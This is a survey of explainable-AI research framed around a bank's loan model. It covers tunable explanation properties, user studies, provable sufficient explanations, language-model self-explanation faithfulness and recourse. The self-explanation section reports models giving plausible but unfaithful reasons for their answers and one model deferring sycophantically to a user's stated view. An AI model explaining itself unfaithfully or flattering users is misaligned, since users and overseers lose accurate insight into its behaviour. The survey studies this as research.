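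Tadesse and colleagues proved that the most probable function approaches the minimizer of the weighted sum as the number of observed gradients grows and the assumed variance of the overall level goes to infinity. The variance must go to infinity because the robustness loss penalizes only differences between explanations, while an ordinary Gaussian process would also pull every score toward a fixed average.

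The bank would compute gradients at a fixed set of inputs, called inducing points, then use the regression formula to produce an explanation for any later applicant. Tadesse and colleagues found that as they added inducing points, the total loss approached that of the batch solution exponentially fast. This held for simple functions and for ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 1,000 images to explain and up to 1,000 others as inducing points.

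The shortcut covers only gradient matching, average robustness and smoothness, so a bank that wants short explanations has to work in batches. It also gives users less direct control over similarity, because they choose a kernel and the similarity weights come from inverting it. These weights can even be negative. For three evenly spaced inputs and the Gaussian kernel that Tadesse and colleagues use, the weight between the two outer inputs is negative, so that term on its own favours different explanations for them.

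### Comparison with SmoothGrad, LIME, AGG and MOFAE

SmoothGrad and LIME don't let users weight properties directly. A user who wants more robust explanations would normally increase δ, which sets the neighbourhood size. Tadesse and colleagues tested the effect of δ on a set of simple functions, most of them with three features, by measuring gradient matching and average robustness at different values. For several functions, changing δ did not trade one property for the other.

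Two of these failures follow from simple algebra. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise with standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². SmoothGrad therefore adds the same amount to every score, which makes the explanations less faithful and leaves the differences between them unchanged. For eˣ, the averaging multiplies every score by a constant, 1.65 when δ = 1, so the explanations become less robust and less faithful. For a sine wave, it multiplies every score by 0.61 at the same δ, and SmoothGrad makes the explanations more robust, as intended. A user who does not know the shape of the function cannot tell which will happen.

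AGG is an earlier algorithm that mixes existing explanations. It searches for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimize a chosen loss, so a user can give it the same weighted sum as POE. Its results are limited by the explanations it mixes, which in this test were three from SmoothGrad and three from LIME. All SmoothGrad explanations of the cubic function differ between inputs by the same amount, so no mixture of them is more robust than any other. AGG did worse than POE on that function.

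MOFAE searches for Pareto optimal explanations, meaning that no alternative improves one property without making another worse. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters a population of explanations and keeps the best. In this test, the population started with the six AGG ingredients and 100 more SmoothGrad explanations. MOFAE returned a random collection of trade-offs with gaps. It missed the most robust explanations for the cubic and exponential functions, and some of its results for a cubic function with interactions were not Pareto optimal. A user could pick the explanation closest to the balance they want, but could not fine-tune that balance.

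POE covered the whole range of trade-offs because all the losses are convex, meaning that the loss of a blend of two explanations is never higher than the same blend of their losses. Every optimal balance therefore minimizes some weighted sum of the losses, and a user can reach it by changing the weights. The choice of weights also affected which feature appeared most important. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, POE's explanations of the cubic function agreed on the most important feature with scores of 0.78 to 0.85, where 1 is full agreement.

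POE was almost certain to do best in this comparison because the researchers scored every method by the losses that POE minimizes. SHAP also did worse than POE on some functions, but SHAP scores are not slopes, so gradient matching penalizes them. The robustness test was unusual because Tadesse and colleagues treated every pair of inputs as equally similar. Under that assumption, the optimal explanation is a blend of the local gradient and the average gradient over all inputs. The results show that adjusting SmoothGrad or LIME is an unreliable way to get a chosen property, but they provide little evidence about robustness between very similar inputs.

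For images, Tadesse and colleagues used a kernel that depends on distance. In their example images, robustness and smoothness remove different kinds of visual noise from an explanation. SmoothGrad improved robustness but not smoothness.

On small problems, POE took less than 0.01 seconds per choice of weights, compared with 0.13 for LIME, 0.39 for SmoothGrad, 33 for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. Tadesse and colleagues list larger inputs as an unsolved problem, because solving a quadratic program gets slow. Gradient matching also does not work for a model made of decision trees, because its output is flat almost everywhere. A self-explanation from a language model has no scores to optimize and needs other tests of faithfulness.

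### Simulated users

POE leaves the choice of weights to the user, and experts disagree about that choice even for a single task. Tadesse and colleagues would put faithfulness first for auditing a model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, also calls for researchers to state which properties a use requires, but gives robustness as its example for regulatory auditing.

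Experiments could settle such questions, but there are too many combinations of tasks, properties and models to test them all on people. Nofshin and colleagues therefore built XAIsim2real to test the combinations on simulated users first, and then the most promising ones on real people.

Their simulated user is a small decision tree that applies at most two yes-or-no tests in a row. It learns a task from ten solved examples. Besides the inputs and the explanation, it receives the sum of each feature value times its score, since a person might do that arithmetic to estimate the model's output. They rounded the numbers to one significant figure to keep the arithmetic realistic. To simulate a user who can do only limited mental work, such as someone under time pressure, they included only the two largest scores in the sum.

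The simulated users had one of three tasks: decide whether a model had used a forbidden feature, predict the model's output, or answer a what-if question about whether a change in the input would raise or lower the output. They got one of four types of explanation: faithful, sparse (only two nonzero scores), robust, or both sparse and robust. The three tasks, three functions to explain, and two kinds of simulated user made 18 combinations for each type of explanation.

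Faithful explanations were best for spotting forbidden features. One function depended only slightly on the forbidden feature, and a sparse explanation left that feature out. In an early draft of the study, users with a limited budget were right 94% of the time with faithful explanations of this function and 53% to 56% with the other types.

The best explanation for predicting outputs depended on the user's cognitive budget. For a function that uses few features at a time, the early draft reports that users with an unlimited budget were right 92% of the time with faithful explanations and 88% with sparse ones. With a limited budget, accuracy fell to 69% with faithful explanations but stayed at 88% with sparse ones. When the function depended on many features, sparse explanations were no better than guessing.

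Robust explanations were best for what-if questions about a function that follows a straight trend with waves on top. For one feature, the function is 20x + 5 sin(20x). Its slope at x = 0.157 is −80, so a locally faithful explanation suggests that raising x will lower the output. But raising x by 1 raises the output by about 15, because the trend matters more than the waves over that distance. The robust explanation gave the slope of the trend, 20, for every input, which made it less faithful near the input but more useful for a large change. If our applicant is considering a £15,000 raise, a robust explanation may help more than an exact local slope.

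### The study with real people

Nofshin and colleagues then selected four conditions in which the simulation predicted a clear difference, including one with time pressure. They recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each person saw one type of explanation for one task, which left a median of only 10 people per group. Participants judged the health of imaginary aliens from measurements such as glow and pulse, so that prior knowledge could not help. They received the explanations as advice from an "alien researcher", with no mention of AI. After ten training cases with correct answers, they answered 30 test questions.

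The simulation predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven held among all participants, and 13 held among the better-scoring half of each group.

| Task | Predicted best explanation | All participants | Better-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat all other types (p < 0.01) | Same result |
| Answer what-if questions | Robust | Robust beat sparse (p < 0.01) | Robust beat all other types (p ≤ 0.01) |
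| Predict the output | Faithful or sparse | Faithful beat sparse-and-robust (p = 0.01) | Faithful beat both robust types (p < 0.01) |
| Predict the output under time pressure | Sparse | No significant difference | Sparse beat faithful (p < 0.01) |

The paper gives p values and plots but no effect sizes, and a study with groups of ten can reliably detect only large effects. The evidence is strongest for forbidden features and weakest for the value of sparsity under time pressure, which appeared only in the better-scoring half of participants. That half is a questionable sample because the researchers selected it by the same scores they then compared, and it contains about five people per group. Its results suggest which explanations help people who have worked out how to use them, but they don't estimate the benefit to an average loan officer.

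The main obstacle for participants was working out how to use the explanations. In at least one condition, scores clustered near 30 out of 30 and near 15, the score expected from guessing. When asked after training to write down their strategy, at most 36 of the 156 participants described a reasonable use of the explanation, such as checking whether the score for glow, the forbidden feature, was zero. Four instead compared glow's score with the other scores, so they would have missed a small but real influence. Sixteen made up rules from the training examples and ignored the explanation. Reasonable strategies were more common when the explanation had the property that suited the task.

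Robust explanations may also have helped with what-if questions partly because they distracted people less. Participants who had them often found good strategies that did not use the explanation at all. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easy to ignore, which leaves more attention for the examples.

### How much faithfulness people notice

POE can reduce a loss by any small amount, but this may make no difference to the person reading the explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this for faithfulness with 200 participants. They showed people graphs of time series and highlighted the part on which a simulated AI had supposedly based its classification. Because they had built the classifier, they knew the right part and could make the highlighting overlap with it by exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.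 Each participant saw one of these levels, practised on 20 cases with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answer in 20 more.

Participants predicted less accurately at 70% faithfulness than at 100%, but lowering it to 55% did not reduce accuracy further. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Lower faithfulness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the AI's rule, and even with perfect explanations only some participants did much better than chance. This resembles the two clusters in the alien study. The results also suggest that a bank might give up a little faithfulness for another property without reducing the loan officer's understanding. However, the experiment does not show where the safe limit lies, and explanations for the compliance officer cannot give up any faithfulness.

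Participants' subjective ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and some who accurately predicted the AI's answers described the wrong rule. People given a flawed explanation may therefore not know that they need a better one.

### Asking people which properties they want

An easier way to choose properties is to ask people which ones matter for a task. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience. Participants rated the importance of 12 properties on a five-point scale for uses such as auditing a model, making a decision with its help, or learning about a subject from it. Each expert considered one of five applications, including loan approval, and the crowd workers all considered an investment assistant. The table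 shows the two groups' combined average ratings for two of the uses.

| Property | Auditing a model | Making a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.66 | 4.22 |
| Openness about the explanation's own limits | 4.36 | 4.24 |
| Completeness (covers everything the model uses) | 4.28 | 3.34 |
| Communicating the model's uncertainty | 4.06 | 4.31 |
| Robustness | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.60 | 4.07 |
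| Low complexity | 2.84 | 3.09 |

The survey and the alien study agree that auditors need faithfulness, but they differ on low complexity. Survey respondents rated it last of all 12 properties for making decisions, while the alien study found some evidence that short explanations help people who have little time. The respondents were imagining the task, with no deadline and no explanation in front of them. They may also have expressed a preference for low complexity by asking for explanations that are easy to understand. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that people's satisfaction with actual explanations was also relatively independent of complexity, though people can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding the model. Their satisfaction depended largely on whether the suggested change seemed feasible,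 trustworthy and complete.

Crowd workers rated explanations that adapt to their needs and preferences higher than experts did, with an average of 3.88 against 3.14. For decisions, experts rated being able to ask follow-up questions higher than crowd workers did, at 4.29 against 3.81. Experts' ratings did not differ significantly between the five applications, but with about seven experts for each, the survey could easily have missed a difference.

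Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights when comparing explanation methods. They warn that the sample was small and that opinions may not match behaviour. The scale is also a problem, because POE's weights have to express how much of one property a person would give up for another, and a rating of importance does not measure that. For auditing, the ratings would make faithfulness only 1.6 times as important as low complexity, which is probably far too little for the compliance officer.

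Adjusting the scores in POE also cannot make an explanation show how certain the model is or where the explanation stops being valid. These are two of the most wanted properties. The bank would have to add this information itself, for example by giving the range of incomes over which a slope holds.

### Simple functions and competing definitions

XAIsim2real used functions with known formulas, and the researchers built most of the explanations by hand from those formulas. The robust explanations were identical for every input, so the study compared constant explanations with changing ones and did not test moderate robustness. For the function that uses few features, a sparse explanation is already perfectly faithful. The researchers made a longer faithful explanation for comparison by adding or subtracting 0.6 in the scores of unused features. The advantage of sparse explanations under time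 pressure is therefore partly an advantage over explanations that contain irrelevant numbers.

The choice of formula could have changed which explanation counted as faithful. Nofshin and colleagues measured how badly each explanation reproduced the function's output. For the function with few relevant features, the error at the input itself was 0.07 for the faithful explanation and 0.34 for the robust one. Over a neighbourhood with a radius of 0.01, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.63.

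For a real model with an unknown formula, Nofshin and colleagues tried generating random explanations and keeping those that scored best on each property, but the results were too similar to be useful. POE can instead produce explanations with different properties for any model whose outputs and gradients are available. A bank could use it to generate explanations of its own loan model at several weights, discard the unpromising ones with simulated users, and try the rest on its loan officers. Tadesse and colleagues did not test POE's explanations on people, so whether this would work on a real model is unknown. The bank would also need a different measure of success, because all the tasks in XAIsim2real had a right answer about the model, whereas a loan officer needs an explanation that improves loan decisions.

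## Explanations designed to be faithful

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds convincing to a person, without being faithful to what the model does. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. A prompt asked Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reasoning it wrote beforehand cited the show's popularity. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

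A loan officer would find low income and high debt convincing reasons for a refusal even if the bank's language model had actually based the refusal on the applicant's name.

### Why there is usually no ground truth

Faithfulness is hard to check because researchers have no list of the model's real reasons to compare an explanation with. They can inspect every number that a neural network computes, but a single answer can take billions of calculations, and none of them is labeled as a reason.

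Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the reasons themselves, as Baer and colleagues did when they built their own time-series classifier. With language models, researchers usually plant a cue, such as a sentence in a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B with the sentence and A without it, a faithful explanation has to mention the professor. Mayne and colleagues expect such tests to lose their value as models improve, because the tests can't measure faithfulness when a model ignores the cue. However, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that their training cues still changed 35% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave to exam-style questions.

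Other tests delete the words that an explanation names and check whether the output changes. But according to *From Plausible to Actionable*, asking a model for an explanation can lower its accuracy, so the researcher may be testing a model that behaves differently from the one that gave the original answer.

Without ground truth, developers can limit an explanation to a claim they can prove, or let a model explain itself freely and test how well the explanation predicts the model's behaviour.

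### Provably sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation is a set of features that fixes the output. As long as those features keep their values, the decision stays the same whatever the other features are. Written out, a set S is sufficient for an applicant x if the decision f satisfies

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that has the same values as x on all the features in S.

A verifier, software that proves statements about every input in a range, can establish this for a neural network. Unlike a gradient-matching loss, which varies by degree, the claim is either true or false of the model.

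Suppose the bank uses a rule with three features. It lends to applicants who earn at least £40,000 and either owe less than £10,000 or have spent at least two years in their current job. It refuses an applicant who earns £30,000, owes £15,000 and started their job a year ago.

| Features held fixed | Could other values of the remaining features lead to a loan? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | No, the rule refuses everyone who earns £30,000 | Yes |
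| Debt and years in the job | No, the rule refuses this combination at any income | Yes |
| Debt | Yes, with an income of £40,000 and two years in the job | No |
| Years in the job | Yes, with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £5,000 | No |

A sufficient set of features is minimal if removing any one of them breaks the guarantee. Income alone and the pair of debt and years in the job are both minimal, but income alone is the smallest possible explanation.

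*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) describes the standard way to find a minimal set. The program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping a feature only if the verifier can't prove that the rest are sufficient. If it tries income first, it drops income, because debt and years in the job are enough, and then has to keep both. If it tries debt first, it drops debt, then years in the job, and ends with income alone. Both explanations are true, but the order determines which one the applicant gets. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) points out that choosing a good order is circular, since it requires knowing which features matter.

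Checking separately whether each feature can be dropped, then dropping all those that can, doesn't work either. The bank still refuses if only the applicant's income changes or only the debt changes, but it lends if the income rises to £40,000 and the debt falls to £5,000.

For the compliance officer, a sufficient explanation can be very strong evidence. If the model also takes gender as an input and income alone is sufficient for this refusal, changing the applicant's gender could not have reversed it, even combined with a different debt or job history. A few test runs might miss a combination that would reverse a decision. But the guarantee covers only this income, and the model might still use gender for people who earn more.

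This explanation is less useful to the applicant. Income alone is enough to explain the refusal, but a raise to £40,000 would not secure a loan, because the debt and the short time in the job would still lead to a refusal.

The guarantee also depends on how far the other features may vary. Many methods for neural networks allow only small changes around the original input, because larger ranges are harder to verify. If income and debt could change by at most £1,000 and time in the job by a few months, the bank would refuse this applicant in every case. The smallest sufficient explanation would then contain no features, so it would be correct but useless to the applicant.

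### The cost of a proof

With three yes-or-no conditions, a person can check all eight combinations by hand. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that a program can do the same without a verifier whenever each feature has a short list of possible values. For a neural network with continuous inputs, checking whether one set is sufficient is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and the hardest cases become impractical as the network grows. Finding a minimal set takes one check per feature. Finding the smallest set is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-hard), because the program has to search through possible sets and account for every input when checking each one.

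Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that is certain to contain the original network's output, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails and the program can't find a real counterexample, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The table gives average times per image for three collections of small images. It also includes Anchors, a faster method that tests a set of features on random samples without proving that the set is sufficient.

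| Images | Proof on the original network | Proof with merged neurons | Anchors | Anchors explanations that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 208 s | 122 s | 0.6 s | 25% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1.2 s | 3% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 0.1 s | 17% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, which searches for a set of features that almost always determines the output, so its explanations can fail a test that allows no exceptions. Still, someone who took those explanations as guarantees would usually be wrong.

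The explanations proven faithful were also long. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, those for handwritten digits contained an average of 204 of the 784 pixels with merging and 409 without it.

Boumazouza and colleagues handle larger networks by dropping many features at once. They calculate an upper limit on how far each feature could push the output toward a different class. Suppose the predicted class leads by 0.12, and three features could reduce that lead by at most 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06. The first two can be dropped together because they can reduce the lead by at most 0.08, but dropping all three might change the predicted class because their limits add up to 0.14. The limits may overestimate a feature's effect, so the explanation may keep features it doesn't need, but the features it drops can't change the predicted class.

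This method produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, where exact methods are impractical. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. In November 2026, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* still reported that verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art networks.

A bank could choose a model that makes the proofs easier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies models that give each feature its own small network and add up the results. Each feature's largest possible effect can then be calculated separately, so a program can find the smallest sufficient set by dropping features in order of that effect, starting with the smallest. This advantage disappears once the model includes interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that finding the smallest set is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard,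 even if the interactions involve only small groups of features. Proofs are therefore realistic for a loan model with twenty inputs and a simple structure, but not for a large language model.

### Testing a self-explanation by prediction

Self-explanations need a different kind of test, because they are free text and the models that write them are too large to verify. Researchers commonly measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs. For a loan decision, the test would work like this:

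1. The model refuses an applicant and explains that the debt is too high for the income.
2. A researcher changes the application, for example by halving the debt.
3. An observer sees both applications and the model's original decision, and predicts its decision on the changed one. The observer then predicts again with the explanation.
4. The researcher runs the model on the changed application and scores both predictions.

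The gain is the observer's accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without them. The prediction without an explanation is essential, because many changes are easy to predict anyway. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 percentage points and the normalized gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

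Mayne and colleagues used this test to obtain their positive results for 18 models. They took 1,000 pairs of inputs from each of seven data sets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The changed inputs were real cases from the same data that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models served as observers, and the explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model being explained.

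The benefit varied by subject, from a normalized gain of 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not intervening when the death tolls are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

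When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the changed input had a different education or occupation, but not if it had a different race, sex or age. So the explanations did not generally mislead by hiding the use of sensitive features. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

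Some prediction errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same input. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the most likely answer to every question would have had a normalized gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### People and models as observers

People gained much less than these model observers did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car, after seeing its answer to a related question. Explanations increased their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

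The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. Participants also saw the explanations only in the second half of the study, so practice may have improved their accuracy. Their confidence rose much more, as one would expect from explanations that are more plausible than informative.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers, which appeared to benefit far more than the volunteers did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gained about 30 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1 gained about 15. But unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong answer.

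In one condition with GPT-4's explanations, the weaker observer's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. Most of this gain came from guessing on 91% of the questions instead of 57%. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its overall accuracy would have risen from 69% to 85%, about half the reported gain.

### Training models to explain themselves better

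Researchers can also use the prediction test as a training signal. Hase and Potts did this with chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. In one version, the model answers a question with a planted cue, and an observer model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence accurately, with up to ten attempts. They then train the first model to produce the reasoning that led to correct predictions and avoid the reasoning that didn't.

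For planted cues, this raised the observer's score for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four data sets. The score combines the share of cue-driven answers that the observer caught with the share of other answers that it correctly cleared. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer caught 87% of cue-driven answers after training, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others.

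The training did not aim to stop the model from following cues. In one example, a user who had eaten their husband's last donut asked whether this was wrong and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user and wrote that the matter was minor. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and gave the same answer as it had before training.

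The second version of the training replaced the planted cues with related questions written by a language model, for example by changing "most" to "least". This raised the observer's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. The reasoning became more informative on two of the four data sets, while on the other two the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. Training on one kind of question did not help with the other, and training on cues that favour an answer did little for cues that warn against one.

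Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on the measured results of experiments. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to predict whether removing a hint from a question would change its own answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. After training, it got both parts right 83% of the time, compared with 9% without training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, got both right 58% of the time.

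Another task was to predict the effect of changing the model's internal state. While the model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced part of that state with the corresponding part from a sentence about Rome. The trained model predicted the effect exactly in 64% of cases, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5% without training. The explanations came from a trained copy of the model and described the original.

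### Explanations of behaviour in ordinary use

Real users' prompts contain many possible causes of a model's behaviour, and nobody knows in advance which one matters. Karvonen and colleagues collected such prompts mainly from WildChat, a data set of conversations with chatbots. An investigator model read 30 responses to each prompt, picked out an unexpected behaviour, and edited the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

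The researchers used these experiments to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on two tasks. The first was to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both models improved considerably, even on prompts from a different source. They became about as good at this as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations.

The other was to explain in their own words why they had behaved as they did. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to five observer models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The untrained models' explanations helped none of them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

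A separate test with planted opinions shows how such training can fail. Users described a quarrel and said who they thought was to blame. After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of the cases where it had made almost no difference. The model had learned to give a plausible cause but not when that cause applied. The larger model distinguished the two cases better, at 61% and 31%. Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to explain the same verdicts and attributed them to the user's opinion every time.

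### Why the findings differ

The numbers in the table are not directly comparable because Hase and Potts compare observers' scores before and after training, while the other studies compare predictions with and without an explanation.

| Study | Explanation | Changed inputs | Observer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for classifying a short profile or resolving a dilemma | Real cases with one or two different features | Five language models | Gain of 4 to 11 points |
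| Hong and Roth | Reasons for a yes-or-no answer | Rewritten questions | 28 people | Gain of 2 points |
| Hong and Roth | Reasons for a yes-or-no answer | Rewritten questions | A weaker and a stronger model | Gains of about 30 and 15 points, partly from guessing more often |
| Hase and Potts | Reasoning trained to report cues | The same question without the cue | A large language model | Improvement of about 35 points |
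| Hase and Potts | Reasoning trained on related questions | Questions written by a language model | A large language model | Improvement of about 2 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Trained explanations of unexpected behaviour | Edits that test possible causes | Five models of different strengths | Gain for weak observers, loss for strong ones |

The results seem to depend most on how the inputs are changed. When the change is a planted cue, one sentence about the cue's influence is enough to predict the answer, and a model can learn to write that sentence. The two versions of Hase and Potts's training show how much easier this is than explaining an answer in general. In Hong and Roth's study, the effect on people ranged from a gain of 6 points on questions with added background facts to a loss of 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. An explanation also can't help much when the new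 question is nearly the same as the old one, because people already expect the same answer.

The behaviour being explained also matters. Most of the models that Mayne and colleagues tested had to describe how they weighed a few features listed in the prompt. But a model that misreads a piece of code may be reacting to a word that neither it nor the user is likely to mention. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this difference in tasks as one reason for their less favourable result.

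A strong observer can also predict much of the model's behaviour from the conversation alone, so an explanation has to add new information to help, and a wrong one is more likely to replace a good prediction. Mayne and colleagues did not use the strongest available models as observers. The gains they measured might shrink with stronger observers, although a stronger observer might also get more out of the same explanation. A bank that tests explanations on a small, cheap model could therefore overestimate their value to an experienced loan officer.

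### Predicting behaviour and describing the process

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model works. For example, two programs could apply the bank's three-part rule in different ways. One checks income, debt and time in the job in turn, while the other looks up each combination in a stored table. They make identical decisions, so any explanation predicts both equally well, but a description of the steps can be true of only one.

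Most of the gain that Mayne and colleagues measured does not require knowledge of the model's internal process. When they replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the original normalized gain. Self-explanations kept a small advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence that models have some privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

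Other evidence on privileged access is mixed. Li and colleagues found a clear advantage when models learned to explain themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and found no such advantage. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may take more training data to appear across a broader range of tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites another negative result, in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their answers are) than another model's.

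Information about a model's internal state may also fail to improve predictions. Karvonen and colleagues gave observers three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, and none improved the observers' predictions. One tool's output often mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

Failed predictions can be more revealing than successful ones. If GPT-5.2 had followed a principle of not taking active measures, swapping the genders would not have changed its answer. Its explanation was therefore wrong about its behaviour, and so also about its process, unless the second answer was a random variation. Mayne and colleagues cannot fully exclude random variation, because they ran each question only once in their main test. It is much less likely in the *Phineas and Ferb* case, which had 30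 responses per prompt.

For many purposes, the bank only needs to know how the model behaves. If the model's explanation of its own decision cites the applicant's debt, the bank can check this by changing the debt and running the model again. The explanation is still useful because it helps the bank choose what to change.

Such checks are harder when nobody knows what to change, or when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested models with no clear incentive to misreport, and they leave open whether their results would hold for models that have one.

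## Explanations designed to be acted on

A faithful explanation of why a model refused a loan can give the applicant nothing to act on. The applicant needs recourse, meaning changes they can make that would turn the refusal into an approval. Researchers first searched for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. They later excluded changes that people cannot make, and then considered how one change can cause others.

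### From the smallest change to a workable plan

The nearest counterfactual that Wachter and colleagues proposed is the simplest version of the problem. Call the applicant's data x, the estimated probability of repayment f(x) and the distance between two sets of data d. The search looks for the x′ that solves

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.70

Suppose our applicant earns £30,000, owes £15,000 and has spent six years in the current job. In a simplified model, each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.008 to the estimate of 0.58, each £1,000 of debt repaid adds 0.01, and each further year in the job adds 0.01. The applicant needs another 0.12. A raise of £15,000, a repayment of £12,000 or another twelve years in the job would be enough.

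The nearest counterfactual depends on how the bank compares pounds with years. If the bank counts £10,000 of income as much as £5,000 of debt or three years of work, the distances are 1.5, 2.4 and 4. The nearest is then an income of £45,000, which most people cannot reach.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) replaced distance with a measure of practical difficulty. For linear models, they used integer programming, a standard technique for optimizing over discrete choices, to find changes that people can make, as described in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025). Suppose our applicant can repay at most £10,000 and raise their income by at most £5,000 before applying again. Repaying £1,000 takes one unit of effort, earning £1,000 more takes two, and staying another year in the job takes three. No repayment or raise within these limits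 is enough by itself. The plan that takes the least effort is to repay £10,000, which adds 0.10, and earn £2,500 more, which adds 0.02.

This plan fails if the applicant has to change employers to get the raise. Their time in the job drops from six years to zero, which lowers the estimate by 0.06 to 0.64, and the bank refuses them again.

Karimi and colleagues dealt with such side effects by adding a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each feature as a function of the features that influence it and of circumstances particular to the person. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, describe how it works. The method first infers the personal circumstances from the applicant's current data. It then sets the features the applicant acts on to their new values and recalculates every feature that depends on them. If A is the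 action and x_A the resulting data, the full problem is

A* = argmin over A of cost(A; x), subject to f(x_A) ≥ 0.70, A ∈ F and x_A ∈ P

F is the set of actions a person can carry out, and P is the set of plausible results, meaning data that a real applicant might have.

| What the search takes into account | Advice to the applicant | Estimate if they follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | Earn £15,000 more | 0.70, but out of reach |
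| Limits and effort | Repay £10,000 and earn £2,500 more | 0.70 with the same employer, 0.64 with a new one |
| Limits, effort and side effects | Repay £10,000 and stay in the job for two more years | 0.70 |

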